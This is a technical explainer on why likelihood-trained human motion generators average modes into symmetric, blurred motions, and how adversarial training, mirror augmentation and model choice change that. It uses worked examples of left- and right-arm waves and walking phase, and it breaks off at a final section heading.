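# Why likelihood-trained generators produce averaged, symmetric motions, and what adversarial training changes

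## What do likelihood training and adversarial training ask of a generator?

A motion generator is a model that produces human movement, for an animated figure or a robot, from a cue such as a sentence or a recording of speech. It learns from recorded movements, and the two training methods differ in what they count as doing well. Likelihood training adjusts the model until the recorded movements are as probable as possible under it. Adversarial training trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell generated movements from recorded ones, and adjusts the generator until the two are hard to tell apart.

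A common view is that likelihood training makes a generator average the motions in its data. On this view, if half the people in the recordings wave with the left arm and half with the right, the trained generator raises both arms halfway, a gesture nobody in the data made, and a discriminator would have ruled that gesture out. To judge this view, we need a few definitions, starting with what the generator outputs.

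### How a motion becomes numbers

A motion is a sequence of poses, one per frame. A pose is commonly written as either the 3D position of every joint or the rotation of each joint relative to its parent, the next joint up the skeleton. *Human Motion Generation* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains that software can convert either form into the other.

Positions and rotations behave differently when averaged. Positions have no built-in skeleton, while rotations keep bone lengths fixed. *Motion Generation*, a survey by Khani, Rampini and colleagues (2025), describes this trade-off. Suppose a straight arm one unit long hangs down in one clip and points sideways in another. Averaging the two rotations gives an arm at 45 degrees. Averaging the two wrist positions gives a point only 0.71 units from the shoulder, which shortens the arm by more than a quarter.

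HumanML3D, a widely used dataset of motions with text descriptions, stores both forms at once. Guo, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text*, built it from 14,616 motion clips and 44,970 descriptions, at 20 frames a second and with at most ten seconds per clip. *VideoMDM* (2026), a paper on learning 3D motion from 2D video, gives the exact breakdown of one frame for a skeleton of 22 joints:

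- 4 numbers for the root, the base joint at the pelvis: its turning speed, its two horizontal velocities and its height
- 63 for the positions of the other 21 joints
- 126 for the rotations of those 21 joints, at six numbers each
- 66 for the velocities of all 22 joints
- 4 flags for whether the heels and toes touch the ground

That makes 263 numbers per frame, or 52,600 for a ten-second clip. Newer systems vary this representation. *MoSAT* (2026), which generates motion from spatial audio and text, uses 272 numbers per frame and omits the foot-contact flags.

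### Why one prompt has many right answers

Each ten-second clip is therefore a single point in a space with 52,600 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space are implausible motions, with limbs flying apart from one frame to the next. A distribution over motions assigns a probability density to every point, high where plausible motions lie and close to zero elsewhere. When the input is text, *Text-driven Motion Generation* (2025) formulates the target as the conditional distribution p(motion | text). Drawing from it repeatedly should give different motions for the same sentence.

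Motions generated from the same description should differ because language leaves so much unspecified. *Human Motion Diffusion Model* (2022) gives the example of "kick", which could mean a soccer kick or a karate kick. "A person waves" doesn't specify which arm moves, how high the hand goes or how many times the wave repeats. Some of these choices vary smoothly, but others split the plausible motions into separate clusters, called modes. Left-arm waves form one mode and right-arm waves another, and hardly any recorded clips fall between them, with both arms half raised.

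### What likelihood measures

Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, defines the likelihood as the probability that a model assigns to the training data. For independent examples it is the product of the probabilities of the single examples. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward on a computer, so in practice everyone works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the location of the maximum unchanged. Write q for the model's distribution and x₁ to xₙ for the n training examples. The objective is then

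maximise (1/n) · [ log q(x₁) + log q(x₂) + … + log q(xₙ) ]

that is, the average of log q(x) over the data. With a prompt c, log q(x | c) takes the place of log q(x). For continuous data such as joint positions, q is a density instead of a probability, and nothing else changes.

A small example shows how the objective ranks models. The data contain equally many left-arm and right-arm waves, and the only other possible output is "both arms halfway".

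| Probability of a left wave | Probability of a right wave | Probability of both arms halfway | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.69 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | −0.92 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | −1.20 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | −∞ |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | −∞ |

The model that matches the data scores highest. This holds in general, because maximising the average log-likelihood is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution p to the model q:

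KL(p || q) = average over the data of [ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

The first term does not depend on the model, so only the second affects training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative modelling, derives this equivalence and concludes that a model receives an infinite penalty if it gives zero probability to something in the data, as the fourth row shows.

In the last row, a generator that always raises both arms halfway gets the worst possible score, so in this toy setting the objective does not encourage averaging.

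High likelihood also doesn't guarantee good samples, because the calculation evaluates q only at recorded examples, never at what the model generates. *Generative adversarial networks*, lecture notes by Grover, warns that a model can combine a high likelihood with poor samples, for instance when it consists almost entirely of noise. Suppose a model is a mixture of 1% perfect model and 99% pure noise. Its density at each real example is at least a hundredth of the perfect model's, so its log-likelihood per example is lower by at most log 100, about 4.6. That difference is small beside a total summed over 52,600 numbers, yet 99 of every 100 generated clips are noise.

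### Squared error is likelihood training with a fixed-variance Gaussian

Many motion models train without any mention of probability. The network f takes the input c, outputs one motion f(c), and training minimises the squared difference between f(c) and the recorded motion x. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that this is likelihood training with one particular choice of q, a Gaussian bell curve centred on f(c), with the same fixed width σ for every input. Taking the logarithm of that Gaussian gives

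−log q(x | c) = ‖x − f(c)‖² / 2σ² + constant

and since σ is fixed, maximising the likelihood and minimising the squared error select the same network.

Bishop splits the expected squared error into the squared distance between the network's output and the conditional mean, and the spread of the data around that mean. The conditional mean is the average of all outputs compatible with the input. No network can change the spread, so the best possible network outputs the conditional mean exactly. For example, suppose the left wrist is at height 1 in half the clips and at height 0 in the rest. Predicting 0.5, a height that never occurs in the clips, gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either real height gives 0.5.

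Bishop also demonstrated this averaging with 1,000 points generated from a wavy curve. He first trained a small network by least squares to predict the curve's height from the horizontal coordinate, and the fit was excellent. He then exchanged input and output, so that some inputs had three valid answers, and the best network he could find predicted values between the branches of the curve. As he put it, "the average of several correct target values is not necessarily itself a correct value". He gave the practical example of a two-joint robot arm, which can reach the same point with its elbow up or down.

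Absolute error, another popular loss, corresponds to the Laplace distribution, and its optimum is the median instead of the mean. It still does not rule out the half-raised arm, because every height from 0 to 1 in the wrist example has the same expected absolute error.

### The main families of generator

Regression of this kind gives one answer per input. The models below produce a distribution instead, and the first four use the likelihood, a bound on it, or a loss closely related to such a bound as their training objective.

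- A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses a clip into a short random code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the clip from the code. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and because the usual decoder is a fixed-variance Gaussian, that bound contains a squared error.
- A normalising flow turns random noise into a sample through a chain of invertible steps. Invertibility makes the likelihood of any recorded clip exactly computable, but it also restricts the design of the network.
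- An autoregressive model produces a clip piece by piece, and its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each piece given the earlier ones. Khani and colleagues distinguish motion models that predict the next pose as real numbers, typically by squared error, from models that choose among a finite vocabulary of movement tokens and can thus give two different continuations half the probability each.
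- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted clips, and generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. Its loss is a squared error with ties to likelihood bounds, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes, but the many small steps let it settle on one mode.

The generative adversarial network (GAN) does without a likelihood. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a game between a generator G, which turns random noise z into a sample G(z), and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a sample came from the data. The objective is

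min over G, max over D:  average of log D(x) over real x  +  average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

Training alternates between the two networks. It updates the discriminator to raise this quantity by labelling real and generated samples correctly, and updates the generator to lower it. Early on, generated samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them confidently, so the second term is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same equilibrium but a much stronger gradient at the start. In theory, with unlimited capacity, the game ends with G reproducing the data distribution.

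Likelihood training evaluates the model at recorded clips, while a GAN's generator learns only from scores on clips it generates. GAN training never compares the generator's output with a particular recording. Goodfellow's tutorial likens this to reinforcement learning, with each noise vector receiving a single reward that does not depend on the outputs from other noise vectors.

### Two failures, and a claim in two parts

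Mode averaging means producing outputs that lie between modes and resemble no real example, while mode collapse means producing only some of the modes in the data. The GAN review *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) illustrates collapse with a generator trained on handwritten digits that outputs only sixes. In motion imitation, where a controller learns to move a robot or simulated body like the people in recordings, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes controllers that end up with a few trajectories that reliably pass the discriminator. For the waving prompt, an averaging generator raises both arms halfway, and a collapsed one performs a flawless left-arm wave every time. A viewer can see the averaging in a single clip but needs many clips to notice the collapse, and may well take it for success after watching one or two.

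Motion researchers have reasoned that likelihood training causes averaging and that adversarial training prevents it. *Learning Individual Styles of Conversational Gesture* (2019), which predicts a speaker's gestures from audio, trains with absolute error, attributes overly smooth motion to "regression to the mean", and adds a discriminator to correct it. That observation concerns a regression loss, which is one narrow case of likelihood training. Goodfellow reports that many people, himself included, once explained the blur of VAEs and the sharpness of GANs by the divergence each one minimises, but that he had since come to doubt this explanation.

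The claim also combines two statements, that likelihood training yields outputs between the modes and that these outputs are symmetric between left and right. Either property can occur without the other. If nine people in ten wave with the right arm, the squared-error optimum lifts the right wrist nine tenths of the way and the left wrist one tenth, which is averaged but lopsided. A clip of somebody clapping is nearly symmetric without any averaging. A symmetric generated clip is therefore weak evidence of averaging by itself, and a lopsided one does not rule it out.

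## Why is the average of many asymmetric motions symmetric?

The average motion is symmetric whenever every motion in the data is exactly as likely as its mirror image, even if nobody in the recordings moves symmetrically.

### The best single answer is the conditional mean

Bishop's result that the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error takes only a little algebra. Let μ be the average of all motions x that fit a prompt, and let a be any single answer. Write x − a as (x − μ) + (μ − a), square it, and average over x:

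average of ‖x − a‖² = average of ‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − a‖² + 2 (μ − a) · average of (x − μ)

The last term is zero because the average deviation from the mean is zero. This leaves the spread of the data plus the squared distance from a to μ, so the best answer is a = μ.

The derivation works for a distribution of any shape, as long as its variance is finite. Bishop points out that least squares therefore cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same conditional mean and overall variance. For example, it gives the same answer for two tight clusters of waves as for one broad cluster centred between them.

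More data does not help, since it only brings the trained network closer to μ. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) describes this limit using "generative expressivity", the number of distinct modes that a training objective allows a model to capture. Direct regression has an expressivity of one, so even with unlimited parameters and data its best output is a single blurred mean.

### Why that mean is its own mirror image

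*Multi-grained Trajectory Graph Convolutional Networks for Habit-unrelated Human Motion Prediction* (2020) describes the two steps needed to mirror a skeleton. The first reflects all coordinates across the plane that divides the body into left and right. The second swaps the left and right joints, because after the reflection the joint labelled "right wrist" is on the left side of the body.

HumanML3D describes each frame with 263 numbers, and mirroring a motion swaps some of them and changes the sign of others. The turning speed and the sideways velocity change sign, for instance, while the height of the pelvis stays the same. This operation, R, is linear because it only swaps numbers and changes signs, so mirroring an average gives the same result as averaging the mirrored motions.

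Now suppose the data are balanced. Replacing every motion x by its mirror image Rx leaves the distribution unchanged, so it also leaves the average unchanged. Writing E for the average over the data,

E[x] = E[Rx] = R E[x]

The first equality uses the balance and the second uses linearity. The average motion therefore equals its own mirror image in every frame.

Each motion x is the sum of a symmetric part, (x + Rx)/2, and a lopsided part, (x − Rx)/2, where Rx is the mirror image of x. Mirroring flips the sign of the lopsided part. In balanced data, each lopsided part occurs equally often with either sign, so the lopsided parts cancel and the average contains only the symmetric parts. The symmetric part of a one-armed wave is a gesture with both arms halfway up.

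With a prompt c, the statement becomes

R E[x | c] = E[x | Rc]

where Rc is the mirrored prompt. Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees*, derive it for any finite group of linear symmetries, and *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2024) contains another proof. Mirroring a sentence means exchanging the words "left" and "right". "A person waves" contains neither, so Rc = c and the conditional mean is symmetric. "A person waves with the left arm" turns into the same sentence about the right arm. The equation then requires only that the two best answers mirror each other, and each can be a proper one-armed wave.

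Speech is a harder case because a voice recording has no left or right to swap, so on balanced data the best single gesture for every recording is symmetric. Speech also determines gesture only loosely. In *Audio2Gestures*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2023) describe a speaker who moves differently each time he or she says "completely". They observe that conventional networks tend to predict the average of all the possible motions, which looks plain.

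The argument extends beyond squared error to any loss that stays the same when the answer and the recording are both mirrored. On balanced data, an answer a and its mirror image Ra then have the same expected loss. A unique best answer must therefore be symmetric, and asymmetric best answers can occur only in mirrored pairs, as they do with absolute error in the wrist example.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) examines a loss that avoids averaging. The loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the exact one, so the best answer is always the most probable value. In the paper's example, a hidden value of −1, 0 or +1 must be guessed from a noisy measurement. If −1 and +1 each occur 40% of the time and 0 occurs 20% of the time, the best guess is always −1 or +1. Every guess is a value that occurs in the data, but 0 is never guessed. Under squared error, the best guess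 can instead fall anywhere between −1 and +1.

### The waving example in numbers

Suppose a wave raises one arm to 90 degrees and leaves the other at 0. With the left arm's angle listed first, the two possible waves are (90, 0) and (0, 90). An even mixture averages to the symmetric pose (45, 45), but if 70% of people use the left arm, the average is (63, 27), which is asymmetric.

| Share of left-arm waves | Best single answer | Its expected squared error | Error of always waving left |
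|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (45, 45) | 4,050 | 8,100 |
| 70% | (63, 27) | 3,402 | 4,860 |
| 90% | (81, 9) | 1,458 | 1,620 |
| 100% | (90, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Always predicting a left-arm wave gives twice the squared error of predicting the average when the data are balanced, but only about 11% more when nine people in ten wave with their left arm. The average therefore has its largest advantage when the data are balanced.

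The average of balanced outcomes can also be physically impossible or unstable. Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems*, study a vertical beam that buckles left or right with equal probability once the load is high enough. The average of the two outcomes is a straight beam, which is unstable under that load.

In another of their examples, two people in a shop each face an obstacle and must step left or right without colliding. They start at positions 1 and 2 and are equally likely to end at (0.5, 2.5), (0.5, 1.5) or (1.5, 2.5). The mean is about (0.83, 2.17), which is symmetric around the midpoint and leaves both people almost directly in front of their obstacles.

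### A perfect sampler has twice the error

The waving problem fits on a single line. Let −1 stand for a left-arm wave and +1 for a right-arm wave, and let real waves scatter around each value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Three strategies then have these expected squared errors:

- Always answering 0 gives 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The 1 is the squared distance to either mode and the 0.01 is the scatter.
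- Always answering +1 gives 0.01 for half the data and 4.01 for the other half, or 2.01 on average.
- Drawing a fresh sample from the true distribution gives 2.02.

The last figure follows because the sample and the recording are independent draws from the same distribution, each with variance 1.01, so the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. Blau and Michaeli prove that the factor is exactly two for any sampler that draws from the true conditional distribution.

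Ranking models by squared error on held-out recordings would therefore put the averaging model first and the perfect one last. A measure that compares whole distributions reverses the order. Hendriks and colleagues ran nearly the same test, with outcomes at exactly −1 and +1, and measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance predictions would have to move to match the true outcomes. Always predicting 0 gives a distance of 1.0. Their VAE reached 0.25, with some samples falling between the two values, and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, reached 0.091.

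Realistic output does not always require doubling the error, however. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024), a paper on image restoration, notes that outputs can match the overall data distribution perfectly with less error than sampling from the true conditional distribution gives. Suppose a hidden value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and we measure it with added Gaussian noise of variance 1. Guessing the conditional mean gives an error of about 0.45, and sampling gives 0.90. Guessing the sign of the measurement gives about 0.63, and those guesses are still half −1 and half +1. This works because the measurement contains information about the hidden value. "A person waves" doesn't indicate which arm, so a generator that reproduces both waves in the right proportion must have twice the minimum error.

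*Naturalistic Head Motion Generation from Speech* (2022) tested whether a large error against the recording makes a motion look wrong. It took 107 clips from Barack Obama's weekly addresses, mirrored the head motion along one rotation axis, and had fifteen raters compare each mirrored version with the original. The error between the two was relatively large, but the raters showed no significant preference (p = 0.95).

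Averaged motion does not necessarily look bad. The same study included a network trained with absolute error to output one head motion per recording. Raters did not significantly prefer the real motion to this network's output (p = 0.12), but they did prefer the real motion to samples from a model with a noise input. One possible reason is that a speaker's head movements are small and stay around a common rest pose, much closer together than the two arm waves, so the average of many plausible movements is itself close to plausible.

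### Averaging in time

Motions can also differ in when they happen. Two people may walk in the same way but start on different parts of the step cycle. Treat the forward and backward swing of a leg as a sine wave, and let f be the difference in phase between the two walkers. Their average is

½ sin(ωt) + ½ sin(ωt + f) = cos(f/2) · sin(ωt + f/2)

where ω sets the pace. The average still swings at the same pace, but with its amplitude multiplied by cos(f/2). A quarter of a cycle between the walkers (f = 90°) leaves 71% of the swing, a third of a cycle leaves half, and half a cycle leaves nothing.

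As misalignment grows, averaging removes fast details sooner than the main swing, because a component that repeats n times per stride has n times the phase difference. If two walkers take one second per stride and are a tenth of a second apart, which is two frames in HumanML3D, their average keeps 95% of the main swing's amplitude, but a movement that repeats five times per second cancels completely. The result is a smooth, slightly weakened walk.

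Averaging also makes the feet slide. While a foot stands on the ground, it moves backwards relative to the pelvis at the walking speed. Averaging two walkers leaves the forward speed of the pelvis unchanged but shrinks the leg swing by cos(f/2), so the foot moves backwards too slowly to stay in place on the ground. In the sine-wave approximation, the foot in the middle of its contact slides forward at the walking speed times 1 − cos(f/2). At 1.4 metres per second and a quarter-cycle difference, that is about 0.4 metres per second.

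Guo and colleagues try to avoid foot sliding by having their decoder also predict which parts of the feet touch the ground in each frame. These contact flags can be averaged too. When one walker's foot is down and the other's is up, the average flag is one half, which matches neither walker.

The difference in phase can also grow. If two people start in step, one at 1 stride per second and the other at 1.05, they are a quarter-cycle apart after five seconds and half a cycle apart after ten. The average of their walks therefore fades from full steps to no steps within a ten-second clip. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in Language2Pose, an earlier system that generates one motion per sentence and whose motions tend to freeze after a short while. Drifting phases would produce this, but they did not isolate the cause, and other faults can also freeze a motion.

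Apart from the small asymmetries of real gait, the mirror image of a regular walk is the same walk half a cycle later. Averaging a walk with its mirror image is therefore the same as averaging two walks half a cycle apart (f = 180°), and the swing of the legs and arms cancels out. The pelvis still moves forward. It also still rises and falls, because it does so twice per stride and a half-cycle shift leaves that motion unchanged. The averaged figure glides along with its legs together, bobbing slightly.

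One remedy is to add a loss term that compares the strength of each frequency within short windows of the motion, regardless of where in its cycle the movement starts. Two walkers out of step have nearly identical frequency strengths, so shrinking the swing doesn't reduce this term. Li and colleagues report consistently better motions after adding it, but they use it alongside losses that compare each joint frame by frame, which still favour the average.

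### Mirror augmentation creates the balance

Recordings of people are rarely balanced between left and right, since most people favour the right hand. *Multi-grained Trajectory Graph Convolutional Networks for Habit-unrelated Human Motion Prediction* therefore adds a mirrored copy of each motion, so that models also train on left-handed movements, which are hard to collect. This practice, called mirror augmentation, makes any dataset exactly balanced, because mirroring the enlarged dataset only swaps each original with its copy.

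In HumanML3D, for example, Guo and colleagues mirrored the motions and swapped words such as "left" and "right" in the descriptions. This doubled the dataset to 29,232 motions with 89,940 descriptions, according to *Motion Generation from Fine-grained Textual Descriptions* (2024).

The effect of mirroring on a prompt depends on whether the prompt mentions a side. Suppose the original data contain 100 clips described as "a person waves", 70 of them with the left arm. The mirrored copies add 30 left-arm and 70 right-arm waves with the same description, for a total of 100 each. The single answer that minimizes expected squared error moves from (63, 27) to (45, 45), and that error rises from 3,402 to 4,050. The answer becomes (45, 45) whatever the original proportion.

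Mirror augmentation balances left and right for prompts that don't name a side, but not for those that do. The README in a public copy of the dataset's code, *HumanML3D*, shows the four descriptions of one kick, all of which mention the left leg or foot. The mirrored motion's descriptions mention the right one instead. The two kicks therefore have different prompts, so training doesn't force a network to average them.

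*Exploring Vision Transformers for 3D Human Motion-Language Models with Motion Patches* (2024) lists 23,384 training, 1,460 validation and 4,380 test motions for HumanML3D after mirroring. The test set thus includes mirrored motions too, so evaluation compares generators with a largely balanced set. The training set is exactly balanced only if each original and its mirrored copy are in the same split. Mirrored files have names that begin with M, so anyone with the file lists can check this by matching names.

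Augmentation has a drawback when real motions are asymmetric. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) uses the term distributional symmetry breaking for data in which an example and its transformed copy are not equally likely, and warns that augmentation may then discard useful information. For example, after mirroring, half of the HumanML3D swings described simply as "playing golf" are left-handed, far more than on a real course. A generator that learns this distribution perfectly will produce too many left-handed golfers, though each swing can still look realistic.

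### A symmetric distribution needs no symmetric samples

A good model of mirrored data should therefore have a symmetric distribution, with left-arm and right-arm waves equally frequent. Each sample should still be a one-armed wave, so symmetry within single samples is a fault. To distinguish this fault from a symmetric distribution, we can measure the left arm's elevation minus the right's in each generated clip, and average both the signed difference and its absolute value over many clips.

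| Generator | Average difference | Average size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Samples both waves equally often | 0° | 90° |
| Always raises both arms halfway | 0° | 0° |
| Always waves with the left arm | 90° | 90° |
| Samples 70% left, 30% right | 36° | 90° |
| Always gives the average of 70/30 data | 36° | 36° |

The average difference alone cannot distinguish the first two generators, although one is perfect and the other never produces a real wave. The average size alone cannot distinguish the first from the third, which has collapsed onto one mode.

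Symmetric samples can also come from a network's design rather than its training. In an equivariant network, mirroring the input mirrors the output. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) explains that the output of such a network has at least the symmetry of its input, so a symmetric input cannot produce a one-armed wave, whatever the data or the loss. The set of valid answers can still be symmetric even when no single answer is.

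A random input resolves this conflict. Hendriks and colleagues give an equivariant network noise drawn from a symmetric distribution. Each noise sample is asymmetric, so each output can be too, while the distribution of outputs remains symmetric.

Without noise, a network that predicts each pose from the previous ones can produce symmetric poses for an entire clip. If it starts from a person standing symmetrically, its best first prediction on balanced data is symmetric. An equivariant network turns symmetric inputs into symmetric outputs, so every later pose is symmetric too, and the figure never raises one arm higher than the other. An ordinary network could still produce an asymmetric pose, because poses with both arms halfway up do not occur in the data and its behaviour on them is unpredictable.

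The proof covers only models that give a single answer per input, not models that can give each wave half the probability. That even split is the best solution under the forward KL, the divergence that likelihood training minimizes.

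## Is the objective at fault, or the model that is fitted with it?

Likelihood training favours in-between motions when the model cannot represent the separate modes, or when training ends before the model has learned them. In both cases the objective affects the kind of error the model makes, as fitting a single bell curve to the two waves shows.

### The two directions of the KL divergence

The divergence that likelihood training minimises, KL(p || q), is the forward KL, and it averages over the data. The reverse KL swaps the data distribution p and the model q, so it averages over the model's own samples:

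reverse KL = KL(q || p) = average over the model's samples of [ log q(x) − log p(x) ]

The forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to motions that occur in the data, while the reverse KL is large when the model generates motions that the data lack. A sample with both arms halfway up therefore adds directly to the reverse KL but raises the forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from the real waves.

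### One bell curve for two waves

As before, −1 stands for a left-arm wave and +1 for a right-arm wave. The two are equally frequent, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and width. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) shows that the forward KL is smallest when this Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data, here 0 and 1.01. The reverse KL is smallest when the Gaussian covers only one wave, and either wave is an equally good choice. The table gives both divergences in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

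| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| Narrow Gaussian on the right wave, spread 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The broad Gaussian is a poor generator. About 71% of its samples lie more than three spreads from the nearest mode, with 51% between the two waves and 20% beyond them. The narrow Gaussian produces only right-arm waves, all of them realistic. Its reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69, because its density near +1 is twice that of the data. Its forward KL is very large because half the recordings lie 20 spreads from its centre.

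The forward KL also rises slowly as the fit gets worse. Moving the waves out to −2 and +2 raises the broad Gaussian's forward KL only from 1.61 to 2.30, while its reverse KL rises from 18.2 to 78. Fisher, Smith and Walsh (2018), in *Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines*, make the same comparison and conclude that likelihood penalises a model too little for producing samples where the data have low probability.

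In theory, the original GAN game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their even mixture. In the waving example, this divergence is 0.22 for the narrow Gaussian and about 0.40 for the broad one, so minimising it favours a single wave. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) also reports that a Gaussian fitted by minimising this divergence matches one mode and leaves out the rest of the data.

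This preference depends on how far apart the modes are. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) fitted a single Gaussian to a different two-part mixture. The best fits had standard deviations of 1.83 for the forward KL, 1.75 for Jensen–Shannon and 1.63 for the reverse KL. All three are broad, which suggests that the two parts overlapped.

### When the model can represent both waves

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the data distribution. A single Gaussian is misspecified for two waves, but a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable weights, centres and widths can match them exactly. It does so when the weights are one half, the centres are −1 and +1, and the widths are 0.1. Both KL divergences are then zero, and they are positive for any other distribution, so the two objectives have the same optimum, and almost none of its samples fall between the waves.

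Near that optimum, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. If the mixture has the right centres and widths but produces 60% left-arm waves instead of 50%, the forward KL is 0.0204 and the reverse KL is 0.0201. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that all f-divergences, a large family that includes both KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon, agree up to a constant factor when the model is close to the data.

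The regression network that outputs a half-raised arm is badly misspecified, because a fixed-width Gaussian around one answer cannot give each of the two waves half the probability. The averaging comes from combining the forward KL with this narrow family of distributions.

A flexible family can still give in-between samples if training stops too early. Suppose a model reproduces the data in nine samples out of ten and puts the tenth in a narrow cluster around 0. Its reverse KL is about 3.9 nats, but its forward KL is only 0.105 nats, so removing the bad samples would improve the log-likelihood by only that much per clip.

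Fisher and colleagues describe this problem in restricted Boltzmann machines, older generative networks that can represent essentially any distribution. Training estimates gradients from small random batches, so it cannot distinguish between models whose likelihoods differ by less than the estimation error. Most of these models place probability where the data have little. Fisher and colleagues argue that standard training therefore lowers the forward KL but tends to raise the reverse KL, which leaves distributions that are too smooth.

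### How a VAE with a Gaussian decoder averages

The distributions that a VAE can represent are much richer than one Gaussian. It draws a code z from a standard normal distribution, turns it into a motion μ(z) with its decoder, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the decoder gave −1 for negative codes and +1 for positive ones, and σ were 0.1, the VAE would reproduce both waves exactly. Training can nevertheless lead to averages, because it maximises this lower bound on the log-likelihood of each recording x:

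bound = − average of ‖x − μ(z)‖² / 2σ² − KL(codes for x || standard normal) + constant

The average runs over the codes that the encoder assigns to x. Averaging then arises in four steps:

1. The encoder assigns each recording a cloud of codes with a centre and a width, instead of a single code.
2. The KL term makes it costly for a cloud to differ from the standard normal distribution. It is zero only if every recording has the same cloud.
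3. The clouds of left-arm and right-arm waves therefore move towards each other and overlap, so some codes can belong to either wave.
4. The decoder has one output per code and a squared error to minimise. Its best output is the average of all recordings that share the code, weighted by how often each recording produces it.

The last step is the conditional mean again, with the code in place of the prompt. To put numbers on it, let the clouds have centres −m and +m and the same width s. Ignoring the small scatter within each wave, the best decoder is

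μ(z) = tanh(m · z / s²)

which passes smoothly from −1 to +1. In the table, m² + s² = 1, so that the two clouds together have the variance of the standard normal distribution.

| Centres of the clouds | Width | KL cost in nats | Decoder outputs between −0.7 and +0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| ±0.5 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 81% |
| ±0.8 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 30% |
| ±0.9 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 15% |

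The noise level σ determines how much the codes for the two waves should overlap. Separating them fully adds at least ln 2 (0.69) nats to the KL term and reduces the squared-error term by 1/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1 the reduction is 50 nats, so separate codes are better. With σ = 1 it is only 0.5 nats, less than the increase in the KL term. Partial separation doesn't lower the loss at that noise level either, so the best VAE ignores its code and always outputs the average.

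Li and Malik (2018) mention in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that there is still a reason to choose a large σ, because it avoids a problem in training. If the noise is narrow and no output is near a recording, the likelihood of that recording is practically zero and gives the training no useful direction.

A real clip contains thousands of numbers, and the squared errors add up over all of them. A left-arm and a right-arm wave differ in many numbers over many frames, so even a VAE with σ = 1 could lower its loss by keeping them apart. Encoding a difference that involves few numbers, such as a flick of the wrist, may reduce the reconstruction term by less than it increases the KL term. A VAE should therefore average fine detail before it averages the choice of arm.

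### What mixtures, flows and autoregressive models do

Bishop's mixture density networks output the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians for each input. With two components, likelihood training places one on each wave. If there are fewer components than modes, at least one component has to cover several modes, and it averages them.

A flow maps random noise to motions through a continuous, invertible function. It can push negative noise values towards −1 and positive ones towards +1. Because the function is continuous, a few samples must still land in between, but a steeper function makes them rarer and raises the likelihood. Goodfellow points out that invertibility requires as many noise values as outputs. A ten-second HumanML3D clip therefore needs 52,600 noise values.

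An autoregressive model that chooses among movement tokens can choose which arm to wave with in its first token. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a wave that starts with the left arm continues with it. *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) describes a different weakness of such models. They are trained only on continuing real sequences, but in generation they continue their own output. After an unlikely beginning they have trouble recovering and may produce a nearly random sequence.

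Scheduled sampling is meant to fix this by sometimes feeding the model its own output during training. Huszár proves that this method has the wrong optimum. If the model is always fed its own output, the best solution for a two-step sequence is to draw the second step independently of the first. In the waving example, half of all clips would then begin with one arm and continue with the other.

### Three symptoms that look alike

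People often use "blur" for three different faults. The waving example separates them.

| Symptom | Samples for "a person waves" | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred mean | Always 0, the same half-raised pose | A random input that selects the wave |
| Added noise | Near −1 or +1, with too much scatter | Leaving out the output noise, or learning its true size |
| Bridging samples | Different values all the way from −1 to +1 | A model that can separate the modes |

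Noise added to a motion clip appears as trembling. If the noise shifts the wrist independently in every frame, with a standard deviation of one centimetre along each axis, then at 20 frames a second the wrist's velocity along each axis fluctuates by about 28 centimetres per second. The underlying gesture can still be a correct one-armed wave.

Many researchers leave out the noise and show only the decoder's output μ(z). Zhang and colleagues call this inconsistent, because the model was trained on the assumption that the noise was there. The effect depends on what the decoder has learned. If the codes separate the waves, leaving out the noise gives clean waves. If σ = 1 and the VAE ignores its code, its noisy samples are distributed almost like the broad Gaussian, so many of them bridge the modes. Leaving out the noise removes that symptom but causes another, because every sample becomes 0.

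### Does the forward KL explain why VAEs blur and GANs do not?

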